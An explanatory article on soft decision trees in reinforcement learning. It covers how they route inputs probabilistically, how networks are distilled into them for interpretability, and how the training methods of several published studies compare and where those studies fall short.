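# Soft decision trees as interpretable policies and value functions in reinforcement learning

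## What a soft decision tree is, and how it chooses actions

A soft decision tree is a machine-learning model shaped like an ordinary binary decision tree, except that each inner node sends an input both left and right, with a probability for each direction, instead of choosing one. These probabilities vary smoothly with the numbers stored in the nodes, so a programmer can train the whole tree by gradient descent, which reduces error in small steps and is also used to train neural networks. The programmer can still draw the trained model as a tree. Some papers call this model a differentiable decision tree.

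In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. Most agents that researchers build this way use neural networks to choose actions, and nobody can tell from a network's thousands or millions of parameters why it picked one action over another. A decision tree small enough to print on a page might show a person what the agent responds to, but it might also perform worse than the network or, if it only imitates the network, describe it inaccurately.

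### States, actions, policies and values

At each time step, a reinforcement-learning agent is in some state, here a list of numbers, and picks one action from a fixed set. In cart-pole, a standard exercise, a pole is hinged to a cart on a track. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and the rate at which that angle changes. The agent can push the cart left or right, and it earns a point for every time step in which the pole stays up. Researchers compare agents by their return, which is the total reward over one episode.

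A policy is the rule that picks an action, or gives a probability for each action, in a given state. A value function estimates the future reward from a state or from taking a particular action in that state. The estimate for a particular action is its Q-value. An agent with good Q-values needs no separate policy, since it can take the action with the highest one. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2020) describes both approaches for soft trees, learning Q-values and learning a policy. Q-learning moves each Q-value towards the reward just received plus the discounted highest Q-value in the next state. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, so that actions followed by high reward become more probable.

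### Why gradient descent cannot train a hard tree

In an ordinary decision tree, called a hard tree, each inner node compares one input variable with a threshold, such as whether the pole's angle is greater than 0.02. This is called a single-feature split. A state follows exactly one path from the root to a leaf, which specifies an action.

Gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to how the error would change if that parameter moved a little. Suppose the threshold is 0.02 and the pole's angle is 0.05. Moving the threshold to 0.021 doesn't change the error, because the state still goes the same way and reaches the same leaf. The derivative is zero until the threshold reaches 0.05, where the output jumps and the derivative doesn't exist, so it never shows which way to move the threshold. Medina-Chico, Suárez and Lutsko (2001) explain in *Backpropagation in Decision Trees for Regression*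 that a hard tree is built from step functions, while standard optimisation routines need smooth ones.

The usual tree-building algorithms don't use derivatives. They take a fixed table of examples and choose splits one at a time from the root down, picking the best available split for the examples that reach each node. An agent's examples keep changing because it visits different states as its policy improves, so the examples used to choose the first split go out of date. Earlier researchers rebuilt the tree from scratch on each new batch of experience, but Silva and colleagues point out that this scales badly and isn't guaranteed to converge.

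### Softening the branches

A soft node replaces the yes-or-no test with a branch probability:

p(x) = σ(β(w·x + b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the state, w holds one weight per input variable, and b is a constant called the bias. The node multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and the bias, and applies the sigmoid function σ, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result, p, is the probability of going left, and 1 − p is the probability of going right. Some papers swap the two, which makes no difference. Because the node combines several variables, its boundary is an oblique split, a slanted line or plane through the space of states.

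The factor β is the inverse temperature. Frosst and Hinton (2017) added it in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* to avoid very soft decisions. A weighted sum of 0.405 gives a branch probability of 0.60 when β is 1, 0.88 when β is 5 and 0.98 when β is 10. As β grows without limit, the node becomes a hard split. Larger weights would have the same effect, so β makes training favour firmer choices without changing what the tree can represent.

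A leaf's path probability, P(leaf | x), is the product of the branch probabilities along the route from the root to that leaf. The path probabilities of all the leaves sum to 1.

The leaves are simple. If the tree is a policy, each leaf stores a fixed probability for every action. If it is a value function, each leaf stores a fixed Q-value for every action. No leaf looks at the state. The state matters only through the path probabilities, which weight the leaves:

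policy: π(a | x) = Σ P(leaf | x) · π_leaf(a)

value function: Q(x, a) = Σ P(leaf | x) · q_leaf(a)

Gradient descent can train the tree because its output is differentiable. If a node sends an input left with probability p, and its left and right subtrees output L and R, the node's output is pL + (1 − p)R. The derivative of that output with respect to the node's bias is β · p(1 − p) · (L − R), and the derivative with respect to a weight is the same expression times the weight's input variable. For a node further down the tree, these derivatives are also multiplied by the probability of reaching it. Learning therefore stalls at a node when p is close to 0 or 1, when the two subtrees give the same output, or when the node is so deep that the probability of reaching it is close to zero.

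### Four leaves and two answers

In a depth-2 tree for cart-pole, the root might send a given state left with probability 0.6. The root's left child sends it left with probability 0.6, and the root's right child does so with probability 0.5. The leftmost leaf gives "push right" a probability of 0.9, and the other three each give it 0.2.

| Leaf | Route | Path probability | "Push right" at the leaf | Contribution |
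|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, left | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.324 |
| 2 | left, right | 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.048 |
| 3 | right, left | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.040 |
| 4 | right, right | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.040 |

The contributions add up to a probability of 0.452 for "push right". The whole tree therefore gives "push left" 0.548, and an agent that takes the more probable action pushes left. But the most likely path, which a drawing would normally highlight, leads to leaf 1, where "push right" has a probability of 0.9. Someone who used the highlighted path to explain the decision would be explaining the opposite action.

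This tree is working correctly. Its most likely path carries 36% of the weight, but the other paths carry 64% and together favour a different action, so the tree chooses that one. Such a low share is not unusual. A path on which every node is 80% sure of its branch carries 51% of the weight at depth 3, 33% at depth 5 and 17% at depth 8. Anyone shown a highlighted path therefore also needs its probability. If that probability times the leaf's probability for its favoured action exceeds one half, the rest of the tree cannot change the choice. Here the product is 0.324, so the path alone does not determine the action.

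Sharpening removes the conflict by changing the policy. If β increases from 1 to 5 while every weight in the example stays the same, the first leaf's path probability rises to 0.78, the whole tree gives "push right" a probability of 0.75, and the agent now pushes right. The switch happens once β passes about 1.6. A soft tree and the hard tree with identical weights can therefore be different policies. This is one reason why discretisation, which converts a trained soft tree into a hard one for people to read, can reduce return.

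Following the more likely branch at every node does not always find the most likely path. For example, if the root goes left with probability 0.6 and the left node splits evenly, each leaf on that side has probability 0.30. If the right node sends 0.9 of its probability to one leaf, that leaf has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, which is higher than either leaf on the left.

When the leaves hold Q-values, the highlighted path can mislead even if it has most of the probability, because Q-values, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Suppose leaves with a combined path probability of 0.8 value "push right" at 10 and "push left" at 8, and the last leaf, with probability 0.2, values "push right" at −10 and "push left" at 8. The weighted averages are 6 for "push right" and 8 for "push left", so the agent pushes left because of a leaf that few readers would look at.

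There are two ways to make a single path fully explain a decision. Frosst and Hinton use only the output of the most likely leaf. They found that averaging over all leaves was marginally more accurate, but rejected it because explaining the average requires mentioning every node in the tree. The other way is to pick a branch at random at each node, according to the node's probabilities, and follow the resulting path. *A 65 nm Trustworthy Hypoglycemia Forecasting Engine Achieving 11.3 nJ per Inference (2026)*, a chip design for predicting low blood sugar, does this to save computation, since a full average over a tree of depth d takes on the order of 2^d steps. Averaged over many draws, the output is the same as the full average. In the example, an agent using this method would push right 45.2% of the time. Each push would result from one path, but that path would lead to leaf 1 in only 36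 cases out of 100.

### What a drawing can hold

A picture of a soft tree needs to show the weights at each inner node, the branch probabilities for a particular input, and the contents of the leaves. When the input is an image, each node's weights also form an image. Frosst and Hinton drew a depth-4 tree trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. At one node near the bottom, only 3 and 8 remain as likely answers, and the weights highlight the two places where extra ink would close a 3 into an 8. In a tree trained on Connect Four positions, the root separates games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre.

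Cart-pole offers no such picture. Each node has four weights and a bias, and the reader has to do arithmetic to interpret them. Large weights mark the important variables only if all the variables have similar scales. For example, a weight of 5 on a pole angle of 0.05 adds 0.25 to the sum, while a weight of 0.5 on a cart position of 1 adds 0.5. When there are more inputs, diagrams start to leave weights out. *Soft Decision Tree classifier* (Shamir, 2025) shows a tree for heart-failure patients with only the largest weights at each node, along with branch probabilities and leaf values. The diagram is legible, but a dozen small weights that push the sum in the same direction can outweigh a large one, and a reader can't tell from the diagram when they do.

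A diagram of a soft decision tree that includes branch probabilities describes only one state, because the probabilities depend on the state. The weights and leaves are the same for all states, but they do not show which states the agent actually encounters, so a leaf that looks important in the diagram may rarely matter during an episode.

### How much a small tree can express

Path probabilities are never negative and, as *Analyzing Tree Architectures in Ensembles via Neural Tangent Kernel (2022)* notes, they sum to 1 in any soft tree. The output is therefore a weighted average of the leaves, and an average cannot fall outside the range of what it averages. For every state x and action a:

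(smallest q_leaf(a)) ≤ Q(x, a) ≤ (largest q_leaf(a))

A soft decision tree blends the values at its leaves, so its output stays within their range. If the leaves of a value function hold Q-values between 0 and 40 for "push left", the tree cannot estimate 41 for any state. Likewise, a policy cannot give an action a higher probability than the highest that any leaf gives it. Within this range, the output changes smoothly with the state, so a few leaves can approximate what a hard tree would need many constant steps to approximate.

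The number of leaves sets a second limit. With two leaves, every output lies on a straight line between two stored answers, however the nodes divide up the states. *Four Ways to Grow a Classifier* (Temel, 2026) measured the effect of this limit in trees that had been deepened by a flawed method. The method turns each leaf of a trained tree into an inner node with two new leaves, both copies of the old one. The two copies give the same output, so L − R is zero and the new node's gradient is zero too. Temel proves that if the new node also starts at even odds, the copies receive identical updates and ordinary training never separates them. Trees grown this way from two leaves to depth 4 therefore still had only two distinct leaves. Compared with depth-4 trees trained from scratch, they were 0.2 percentage points ahead on average on 13 datasets with two classes, but 40.2 points behind on seven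 datasets with four to eleven classes. Adding a little random noise to the new leaves fixes the problem. These are classification tasks, but the same limit applies to an agent with ten actions and a tree with too few leaves to tell them apart.

Counting parameters is easy. A tree of depth d has 2^d − 1 inner nodes, each with k weights and a bias for k inputs, and 2^d leaves, each with a number for every one of A actions:

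(2^d − 1)(k + 1) + 2^d · A

A depth-2 tree for cart-pole has 3 × 5 + 4 × 2 = 23 parameters, while a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units has 450. Each extra level roughly doubles the tree's count, so a depth-5 tree has 219 parameters and a depth-8 tree has 1,787, more than the network. Published counts sometimes differ from this formula. *CDT (2020)*, a paper on a more compact kind of tree, reports 343 parameters for a depth-5 soft tree with eight inputs and four outputs, but the formula gives 407. The difference of 64 equals the number of parameters in 16 of the tree's 32 leaves.

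### Where the idea came from

The soft decision tree's architecture predates its name. *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1993), an MIT memo later published in *Neural Computation* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1994), described a tree with soft, oblique splits at its inner nodes and a small linear model, called an "expert", at each leaf. Jordan and Jacobs used soft splits to make the estimates more reliable. Every hard split leaves each side with less data to learn from, whereas with soft splits an example near a boundary can inform both sides. They were not aiming for readability, and the experts still computed something from the input. *Variational Boosted Soft Trees* (2023) adds that a mixture of experts explicitly treats the leaf an input belongs to as a hidden variable to be inferred, while a soft tree does not.

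Suárez and Lutsko (1999), in *Globally optimal fuzzy decision trees for classification and regression*, started with an ordinary hard tree grown by CART, a standard algorithm. They kept its shape, softened its splits and then tuned all the parameters together. Their abstract calls the result "easily interpretable". Two years later, writing with Medina-Chico, they conceded that some interpretability is lost because no single leaf is responsible for a prediction. The four-leaf example has the same problem, which they had recognized long before anyone used such a tree to control an agent.

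The name is usually associated with İrsoy, Yıldız and Alpaydın, who let the tree grow in *Soft Decision Trees* (2012) by splitting a leaf only when the split reduced the error on held-out data. On a noisy wave-shaped curve, their soft tree needed four leaves, while a hard tree with comparable accuracy needed 19. On ten regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number, the soft trees were always smaller, and they were significantly more accurate on six and level on four. In classification, they did better on three datasets, worse on two and equally well on five. On one collection of spam e-mails, the soft tree was only 78.38% accurate, compared with 90.14% for the hard tree. They concluded that soft trees suit problems where blending neighbouring answers helps. That seems to include value functions, which also predict a number, but less obviously policies that must switch abruptly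 from one action to another.

### Frosst and Hinton's distilled tree

The reinforcement-learning work draws most on Frosst and Hinton, who adapted soft trees to explain neural networks. They used distillation, which means training a network first and then training a simpler model, in this case a soft tree, to reproduce its outputs. The tree learns more from these outputs than from the dataset's labels because the outputs also show how ambiguous each image is. For example, the network might give an image labeled 3 a 70% probability of being a 3 and a 28% probability of being an 8.

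They chose the shape of the tree in advance and trained all its nodes at once. Their loss function compares every leaf with the target separately and weights the comparison by the path probability. As printed, their formula takes the logarithm of a negative number; the version that fits their own description is

loss(x) = −Σ P(leaf | x) · Σ T_k · log Q_leaf(k)

where T_k is the target probability of class k and Q_leaf(k) is the probability that the leaf gives it. (This Q is a probability and has nothing to do with Q-values.) The more obvious choice would be to average the leaves first and compare the average with the target, as Temel does.

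Suppose "push left" is the right answer in the four-leaf tree example. The average gives it a probability of 0.548, for a loss of 0.60. Frosst and Hinton's loss is 0.97, and 0.83 of that comes from leaf 1, which gives the right answer a probability of only 0.1. Training will therefore either change leaf 1 or route this state away from it. Each leaf has to give a decent answer by itself for the inputs that reach it, as it should if only the most likely leaf will be used.

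Trees trained with this loss alone tended to get stuck. Some inner node would begin to send nearly everything to one side, its p(1 − p) would shrink towards zero, and half of the subtree would go to waste. Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for unbalanced branches. For each inner node i they computed α, the average probability of taking one given branch over a batch of training examples, with each example weighted by its probability of reaching the node. The penalty is

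C = −λ · Σ [0.5 · log α_i + 0.5 · log(1 − α_i)]

with λ setting its strength. Before multiplication by λ, a node that splits its traffic evenly contributes 0.69, and one that sends 99% of it one way contributes 2.31. Deep in the tree an even split may be plain wrong, since a node there might have to separate a common class from a rare one. They therefore halved the strength with every level, and they averaged α over longer stretches of training for deeper nodes, which see few examples in any one batch. Both adjustments raised accuracy.

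On MNIST, a depth-8 tree reached at most 94.45% accuracy when trained on the labels alone, and 96.76% when trained on a blend of the labels and a network's outputs. The network itself scored 99.21%. This distillation changed only the training targets and closed about half of the gap, but the tree still made about four times as many mistakes as its teacher. Distillation also raised accuracy from 78.63% to 80.60% at predicting the outcome of a game from Connect Four positions, and from 78.0% to 81.0% on a dataset of letters described by numerical attributes. The teacher for the letters, an ensemble of networks, scored 95.9%, so the tree closed only a sixth of that gap.

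The tree pictured in the paper has depth 4 and 15 inner nodes, and the paper gives no accuracy for it. The tree that scored 96.76% is larger, with depth 8 and 255 inner nodes. Each inner node has a weight for every one of the 784 pixels, which can be shown as an image, so following even a single path through the larger tree involves eight of these images.

In later tests, soft trees were again respectably accurate but seldom the best. Shamir trained depth-3 soft trees, without distillation, on seven medical datasets and scored them by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random one without it. The soft trees averaged 0.87, compared with 0.83 for hard trees of the same depth, 0.88 for logistic regression, and 0.89 for random forests, which combine many hard trees. Logistic regression is in effect a soft tree with a single decision node and two leaves.

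## Copying a trained network into a soft tree

Frosst and Hinton's method carries over to reinforcement learning with little change. A researcher trains a network on the task, lets it act for many episodes, and records each state and the action the network took. The researcher then trains a soft tree on these records. The tree can then act in the network's place, and the researcher compares their returns. Two early studies did this. One, in 2019, used a video game and focused mainly on interpreting the finished tree. The other, in 2020, used standard control tasks and mainly measured how well the tree copied the network.

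### A tree copied from a Mario player

In the workshop paper *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies in Soft Decision Trees*, Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) copied a deep network that played the Mario AI benchmark, a research version of the platform game, into soft trees of fixed depth. According to the abstract, the inner nodes form a hierarchy of filters, and inspecting these filters shows which input features lead to which action probabilities. They call the work preliminary, and the abstract gives no results for how well the tree plays.

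The details of the input, training and result come from Tom Bewley's reading notes, *Weekly Readings #14* (2020). The game turns each frame into a 10 by 10 grid, which the tree receives instead of pixels. Each cell holds an integer code for the kind of object in it, such as 0 for an empty cell and 11 for ground. Each inner node therefore has 100 weights, one per cell, and a bias.

The tree is trained to match the network's whole action distribution, not just the action it chose. The loss and the penalty for unbalanced branches follow Frosst and Hinton.

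To interpret a node, Coppens and colleagues arranged its 100 weights in the shape of the grid and coloured each cell by its weight, producing a heat map laid out like the game screen. According to Bewley, they treated the maps as something like an attention visualisation, which shows the parts of the input a model relies on. He found the discussion "semi-convincing". In the slides for *When RL and Control meet*, Nowé (2025), one of Coppens's co-authors, still presents the filters as showing "important regions of the state".

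Bewley also reports that the copy performed significantly worse than the network, and that making the tree deeper helped only slightly. So even a perfect reading of the maps would explain the weaker copy rather than the network people wanted to understand.

### What a large weight on a cell means

A cell's effect on a node is its weight multiplied by the code in the cell, but the heat map shows only the weight. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up paper on the same benchmark, prints the grid for one frame. In that grid, 74 of the 100 cells contain 0, including a bottom row that lies outside the game frame. If a soft tree received this grid, 74 of each node's weights would have no effect, however bright they looked on the heat map. Another 15 cells contain 11, a fairly large code,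 so with equal weights everywhere they would supply 62% of the node's sum.

Training makes this worse because the derivative for a weight is proportional to its input. Under plain gradient descent, the weight for a cell containing 11 gets an update 11 times as large as it would if the cell contained 1. The weight for a cell that is always empty gets no update, so it keeps its random starting value. The finished map therefore partly shows where high-numbered objects tend to be and partly shows these random starting values.

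A cell can also have a large weight and a large code without affecting which branch is more likely. If the cell under Mario always contains ground, a weight of 2 adds 22 to the sum in every frame, and a bias of −22 cancels it, but the cell still looks bright on the map. Cells that change together cause a similar problem. If a platform always fills four neighbouring cells or none of them, weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1 have exactly the same effect as 4, 0, 0 and 0, or as 10, −2, −2 and −2. A reader would explain the same behaviour differently from each of these three maps.

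Bewley objected to the codes themselves because they impose an artificial order on the object types. Each node has one weight per cell, so its response must rise or fall steadily with the code. If object 16 pushes the sum up, object 9 pushes it up less and object 4 less still, and no weight can make the node respond one way to object 9 and another way to both of the others. In the 2020 version of the task, the agent collects red coins and avoids green and blue ones. If the code for red fell between the other two, separating a red coin in a given cell from both of the others would take two nodes, one to distinguish it from green and one from blue.

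Renumbering the objects would change the map but not the game. If ground had the code 1 instead of 11, a node would need a weight 11 times as large on a ground cell to get the same effect. Frosst and Hinton's digit pictures don't have this problem, because a higher pixel value means more ink. The ordering of the codes may also be one reason the Mario copy played poorly and gained so little from depth. A network with hidden layers can recombine the codes, while each extra level of a soft tree only adds more weighted sums of the same raw numbers. But the game has 100 inputs, so there are plenty of other possible reasons.

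A better way to find out what matters is to multiply each weight by the code in its cell, which gives an exact breakdown of the node's sum for that frame. Replacing the object in one cell and recomputing the action probabilities tells us more, because it accounts for every node and leaf. The same replacement can be tested on the original network. If removing a coin changes the tree's action but not the network's, the explanation applies only to the tree.

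The 2020 paper avoids the ordering by giving each cell 24 inputs, one for each thing it can contain, for a total of 2,400. The input for the object present is 1 and the rest are 0. A soft tree built on these inputs would have 24 heat maps at every node, or 168 for a tree of depth 3, so this encoding would remove most of the readability that made the maps attractive.

### Rules in place of filters

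In 2020, Coppens and colleagues switched to an ordered list of if-then rules instead of building that tree. They argued that the earlier filters show which features are important, while rules also give the features' values. For example, one rule moves Mario right if there is a brick in one specific cell and a red coin in another.

Their first list of ten rules got low returns, although the algorithm had chosen the rules for how well they matched the network's actions. The rules relied too much on jumping. Jumping is the best action most of the time, but Mario also has to move right to finish the level. The researchers ran the network for another episode, collected the states in which the rules disagreed with it, and added exceptions to the rules that caused the disagreements. Over 50 episodes, the refined list's returns largely overlapped with the network's.

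A wrong action can ruin an episode in some states and have little effect in others. Some disagreements between the tree and the network aren't mistakes, because when the network gives two actions nearly equal probabilities, either will do. The rule-finding method therefore accepts any action with at least 90% of the top action's probability. A soft tree trained on the network's full action distribution also receives this information, but a score that only counts how often the tree's action matches the network's ignores it.

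### Four ways to measure a copy

Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning with Soft Decision Trees*, tried to measure copies more systematically. They argued that return alone doesn't show how well a tree matches or explains the network, especially when the tree scores lower. They copied deep Q-networks (DQNs), which are neural networks that learn Q-values, by training soft and hard trees of depths 2 to 9 only on the networks' chosen actions. Without the networks' probabilities or Q-values, these trees couldn't learn that two actions were nearly tied.

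They used four measures. Return is the mean over 100 test episodes. The parameter count stands in for how easy the tree is to understand. Fidelity is the share of states in which tree and network choose the same action, and they computed it over an evenly spaced grid of states:

fidelity = (grid states with the same action) / (all grid states)

The fourth measure compares value functions. A copied tree stores actions and no estimates of future reward, so Dahlin and colleagues obtained its values by experiment. They started each controller in a state s, let it run, and recorded the return, which gives V_net(s) for the network and V_tree(s) for the tree. They call these empirical value functions. For m starting states, the error is

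error = √[ (1/m) · Σ (V_net(s) − V_tree(s))² ] / max |V_tree(s)|

Fidelity and this error can rank two copies in opposite order. For example, a corridor has ten cells, with a pit just after cell 5 and a goal worth 1 point at the right-hand end. The network walks right from every cell except cell 5, where it jumps, so its value is 1 everywhere. A copy that always walks has a fidelity of 90%, because it differs from the network only in cell 5. But it falls into the pit from any start in cells 1 to 5, so its value there is 0 and its error is √(5/10), or 0.71. A copy that always jumps agrees with the network only in cell 5, so its fidelity is 10%. If a jump on flat ground also moves it one cell to the right, it reaches the goal from every cell and its error is 0.

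The difference arises because fidelity counts each state once, while a wrong action lowers the value of every state that leads to it. Long episodes also give a copy many chances to go wrong. A copy that agreed with the network 98% of the time, independently at each step, would complete 154 steps without a disagreement in only about 4% of episodes. After a disagreement, it may reach states that the network never visited and that are therefore missing from the training data.

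The error does not show whether the copy does better or worse than the network. Its divisor also depends on the tree. If every return is negative, the largest absolute value is the tree's worst return, so a worse tree can have a larger divisor and a smaller error. If returns are positive, a tree that never does well has a small divisor, which inflates its error.

### Mountain Car and cart-pole, depth by depth

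Dahlin and colleagues tested the trees on two tasks, Mountain Car and cart-pole, with episodes limited to 200 steps in both. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car in a valley has to back up one slope to gain enough momentum to climb the other. The state is the car's position and velocity, the actions are to push left, push right or do nothing, and the car loses a point at each time step. The trees learned from 167,085 recorded states in Mountain Car and 148,452 in cart-pole, with equal numbers of examples for each action.

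| | Mountain Car | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 1,419 parameters, return −154.05 | 38,531 parameters, return 200 |
| Soft trees: fidelity | highest at depth 5 | highest at depth 9 |
| Soft trees: return | mean below the network at every depth; depth 5 comes close | 200, within confidence bounds, at depths 2 to 5 and 7 |
| Hard trees: fidelity | rises with every level | about the same at every depth |
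| Hard trees: return | matches or slightly beats the network from depth 7 | 200 at every depth except 3 |
| Value-function error | nearly flat; rises slightly for hard trees | generally falls up to depth 8 |
| Parameters of a well-performing soft tree | 190 (depth 5) | 52 (depth 3) |
| Parameters of a well-performing hard tree | 330 (depth 7) | 6 |

In Mountain Car, a fidelity of roughly 80% was enough for a return comparable to the network's. Beyond a depth of 5, soft trees agreed with the network less often, which Dahlin and colleagues attribute to overfitting to peculiarities of the recorded examples. Fidelity predicted return better than value-function error did. For example, hard trees agreed with the network more often as they got deeper, and from depth 7 they scored at least about as well as the network, even though their value-function error gradually rose.

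The 95% confidence intervals for the depth-5 soft tree and the network overlap, but this doesn't establish that the tree performs as well, because two such intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. The intervals also come from 100 episodes with each trained controller, so they don't show how much a tree's return would vary between training runs.

A copied policy is easier to check in Mountain Car than in Mario because Mountain Car has only two inputs. A researcher can plot the entire policy, with position on one axis, velocity on the other, and a colour for each action. The soft trees divide the plane with slanted boundaries, and the hard trees approximate the same regions with increasingly fine rectangular steps. The plots show exactly where tree and network disagree, without anyone having to interpret the weights. Weights can be hard to interpret even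 with two inputs. Dahlin and colleagues read the root of a depth-3 tree as depending mostly on velocity, but position ranges over 1.8 units and velocity over only 0.14, so the two weights are directly comparable only if the inputs were rescaled first.

Cart-pole is a poor test of what a soft tree can preserve, because the task needs almost none of what a network with 38,531 parameters could learn. A hard tree specified by six numbers, three for variables and three for thresholds, averaged the maximum return. Fidelity was also a poor guide to return, since the depth-9 soft tree agreed with the network most often but isn't among the depths that Dahlin and colleagues list as reaching 200.

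They suspect that the grid is the cause. It covers the whole track and every pole angle up to the 12 degrees at which an episode ends, but each episode starts near the centre with the pole almost upright, and a good controller keeps it there. Many grid states may therefore rarely occur. The grid's range for the two velocities is too narrow, because it stops at 0.05, the limit for a random starting state, and a cart that the agent has been pushing can easily move faster.

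Dahlin and colleagues conclude that in Mountain Car the soft tree performs comparably to the network with fewer parameters than the hard trees that do so, but this depends on how the parameters are counted. They say they count two numbers for each inner node of a hard tree, a variable and a threshold. A depth-7 tree has at most 127 inner nodes, so it could have at most 254 parameters under this rule, yet they report 330. They would get 330 for a tree with 82 inner nodes and 83 leaves if they counted two numbers for every node, including the leaves. Under their stated rule, that tree would have 164 parameters, fewer than the soft tree's 190. Adding one stored action for each leaf would bring its total to 247, more than the soft tree's.

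A count is also a poor measure of how much work a tree takes to read. A person following one decision in the hard tree makes at most seven comparisons, each on a single variable. In the soft tree, they compute five weighted sums along one path, or 31 if the action comes from the average over all leaves.

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) describes copying expert networks into several kinds of small program, and reports that no one kind gave the best trade-off between interpretability and performance on every task. More interpretable copies didn't necessarily perform worse, and some performed better, which is consistent with the earlier results for deeper hard trees in Mountain Car.

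## Training a soft tree directly by reinforcement learning

When a tree is trained to copy a network, an explanation of the tree may not hold for the network. In a 2020 AISTATS paper, Silva and colleagues avoided this problem by training the soft tree without a network, letting it act in the environment and learn from the rewards. They then converted the trained soft tree into a hard tree for people to read. The hard tree can behave differently from the soft tree, so an explanation of the hard tree may not hold for the soft tree that learned the task.

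They also compared Q-learning and a policy gradient on the smallest possible tree to see which trains such trees better.

### The gradients of a one-node tree

Suppose the state is a single number s, and a tree's only node compares it with a threshold φ:

p(s) = σ(β(s − φ))

Here p(s) is the probability of taking the branch for high states, which ends in leaf H. The branch for low states has probability 1 − p(s) and ends in leaf L. If the tree is a Q-function, its output for action a is

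Q(s, a) = p(s) · q_H(a) + (1 − p(s)) · q_L(a)

Raising the threshold lowers p, so its derivative is the one for a bias with the sign reversed. The derivatives for the leaves are simply the path probabilities:

∂Q/∂φ = −β · p(1 − p) · [q_H(a) − q_L(a)]

∂Q/∂q_H(a) = p and ∂Q/∂q_L(a) = 1 − p

Q-learning multiplies the derivative by a prediction error. If the agent takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the threshold changes by

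Δφ = η · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)] · ∂Q/∂φ

where η is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

If the tree is a policy, the leaves hold action probabilities, and the output π(a | s) has the same form. A policy gradient uses the derivative of the logarithm of π, which means dividing by π. It then multiplies by G, the discounted reward that the agent collects from this step onwards:

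Δφ = η · G · (−β · p(1 − p) · [π_H(a) − π_L(a)]) / π(a | s)

Both updates contain p(1 − p) and the difference between the leaves, so both can stall, as in any other soft node. One is multiplied by G, the reward that followed, and the other by the prediction error, which measures only whether the tree's estimates are consistent with one another and can be zero even when the agent is acting badly.

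### A chain of four states

Silva and colleagues applied these updates to a chain of four states, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. The agent can move one state left or right. Each step in state 2 or 3 earns 1 point, and the episode ends when the agent reaches state 1 or 4. The best policy is to move right from state 2 and left from state 3, alternating between the two. A hard tree can express this policy with any threshold between 2 and 3. The best threshold for a soft tree is 2.5, which is equally far from both middle states.

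They fixed the leaves in advance and varied only the threshold. In the policy tree, leaf H gives "left" a probability of 0.99, and leaf L gives "right" the same probability. In the Q-tree, the correct move at each leaf has the value of staying in the middle forever, which is 1/(1 − γ), or 20 when γ is 0.95. A wrong move earns 1 point and ends the episode, so its true value is 1. They derive this value in the appendix, although a formula in the main text gives 18.05.

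With the true leaf values, a β of 10 and a threshold of 2.8, the node sends state 3 to leaf H with probability 0.88, and the tree's value for moving left from state 3 is 17.74. The agent moves left, earns 1 point and arrives in state 2, where the tree's value for the best move is 19.99. The prediction error is 1 + 0.95 × 19.99 − 17.74, or about 2.25, and the derivative of the value for moving left with respect to the threshold is about −20. With a learning rate of 0.001, the threshold falls by 0.045 to 2.755, which is the right direction. The policy tree's threshold also falls after this move, because the derivative of the log probability of moving left is −1.18 and the reward that follows is positive.

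Silva and colleagues summed the updates over an episode for each threshold and looked for sums of zero, where learning could stop. The Q-learning updates summed to zero at five thresholds, only one of which was 2.5. The policy gradient updates summed to zero at one threshold, near 2.465. This is slightly below 2.5 because the agent always starts on the same side of the chain. Starting from the other middle state gives 2.535, and the average of the two is 2.5.

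Averaged over the actions the agent might pick, the policy gradient pushes the policy toward the action that earns more. In state 3 that is moving left, which calls for a lower threshold, and in state 2 it is moving right, which calls for a higher one. These two effects cancel at a single point between the states, where the gradient is zero.

In *Learning Differentiable Decision Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, a post on his website, Silva calls the other four Q-learning points suboptimal local minima. He recommends policy gradients for training soft trees in reinforcement learning.

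### How far the chain supports that advice

The chain shows at most that Q-learning can misplace a threshold even when the leaves are correct. Even this seems to depend on how the update handles the end of an episode.

At a threshold of 3.5, the Q-tree sends state 3 to the wrong leaf with probability 0.993, so its estimated value for moving right from there is 19.87. The agent moves right, earns 1 point, and the episode ends. Because standard Q-learning assigns no future reward to an end state, the prediction error is 1 − 19.87 = −18.87, which pushes the threshold down towards 2.5. With the true leaf values and an agent that always takes the higher-valued move, the update points towards 2.5 from every other threshold, so it is zero only at 2.5.

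If the update uses the tree's own estimate for state 4, also 19.87, the error becomes 1 + 0.95 × 19.87 − 19.87, or 0.006. The threshold then settles near 3.5, even though the agent runs off the end of the chain, and there is a matching point near 1.5. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Differentiable Decision Trees* (Jimenez Rodriguez, Killian and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the analysis published without Silva, gives the update with no exception for end states. Some of the five zeros may therefore come from this omission and have little to do with soft trees.

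The policy gradient's good result also depends on the exact set-up. In the 2019 version, which used a slightly different one, the gradient vanished at a threshold of about 2.19. With a β of 10 and the same leaves, a policy tree with that threshold moves the wrong way from state 2 about 14% of the time, compared with 2% at a threshold of 2.5.

For their second argument, Silva and colleagues integrate each update over the threshold. The resulting curve for the policy gradient has a single peak near 2.5, where the return is also highest, while the curve for Q-learning has several peaks. But Q-learning's update reduces prediction errors and does not follow the slope of the return, so its integral needn't match the return, whatever kind of model is used.

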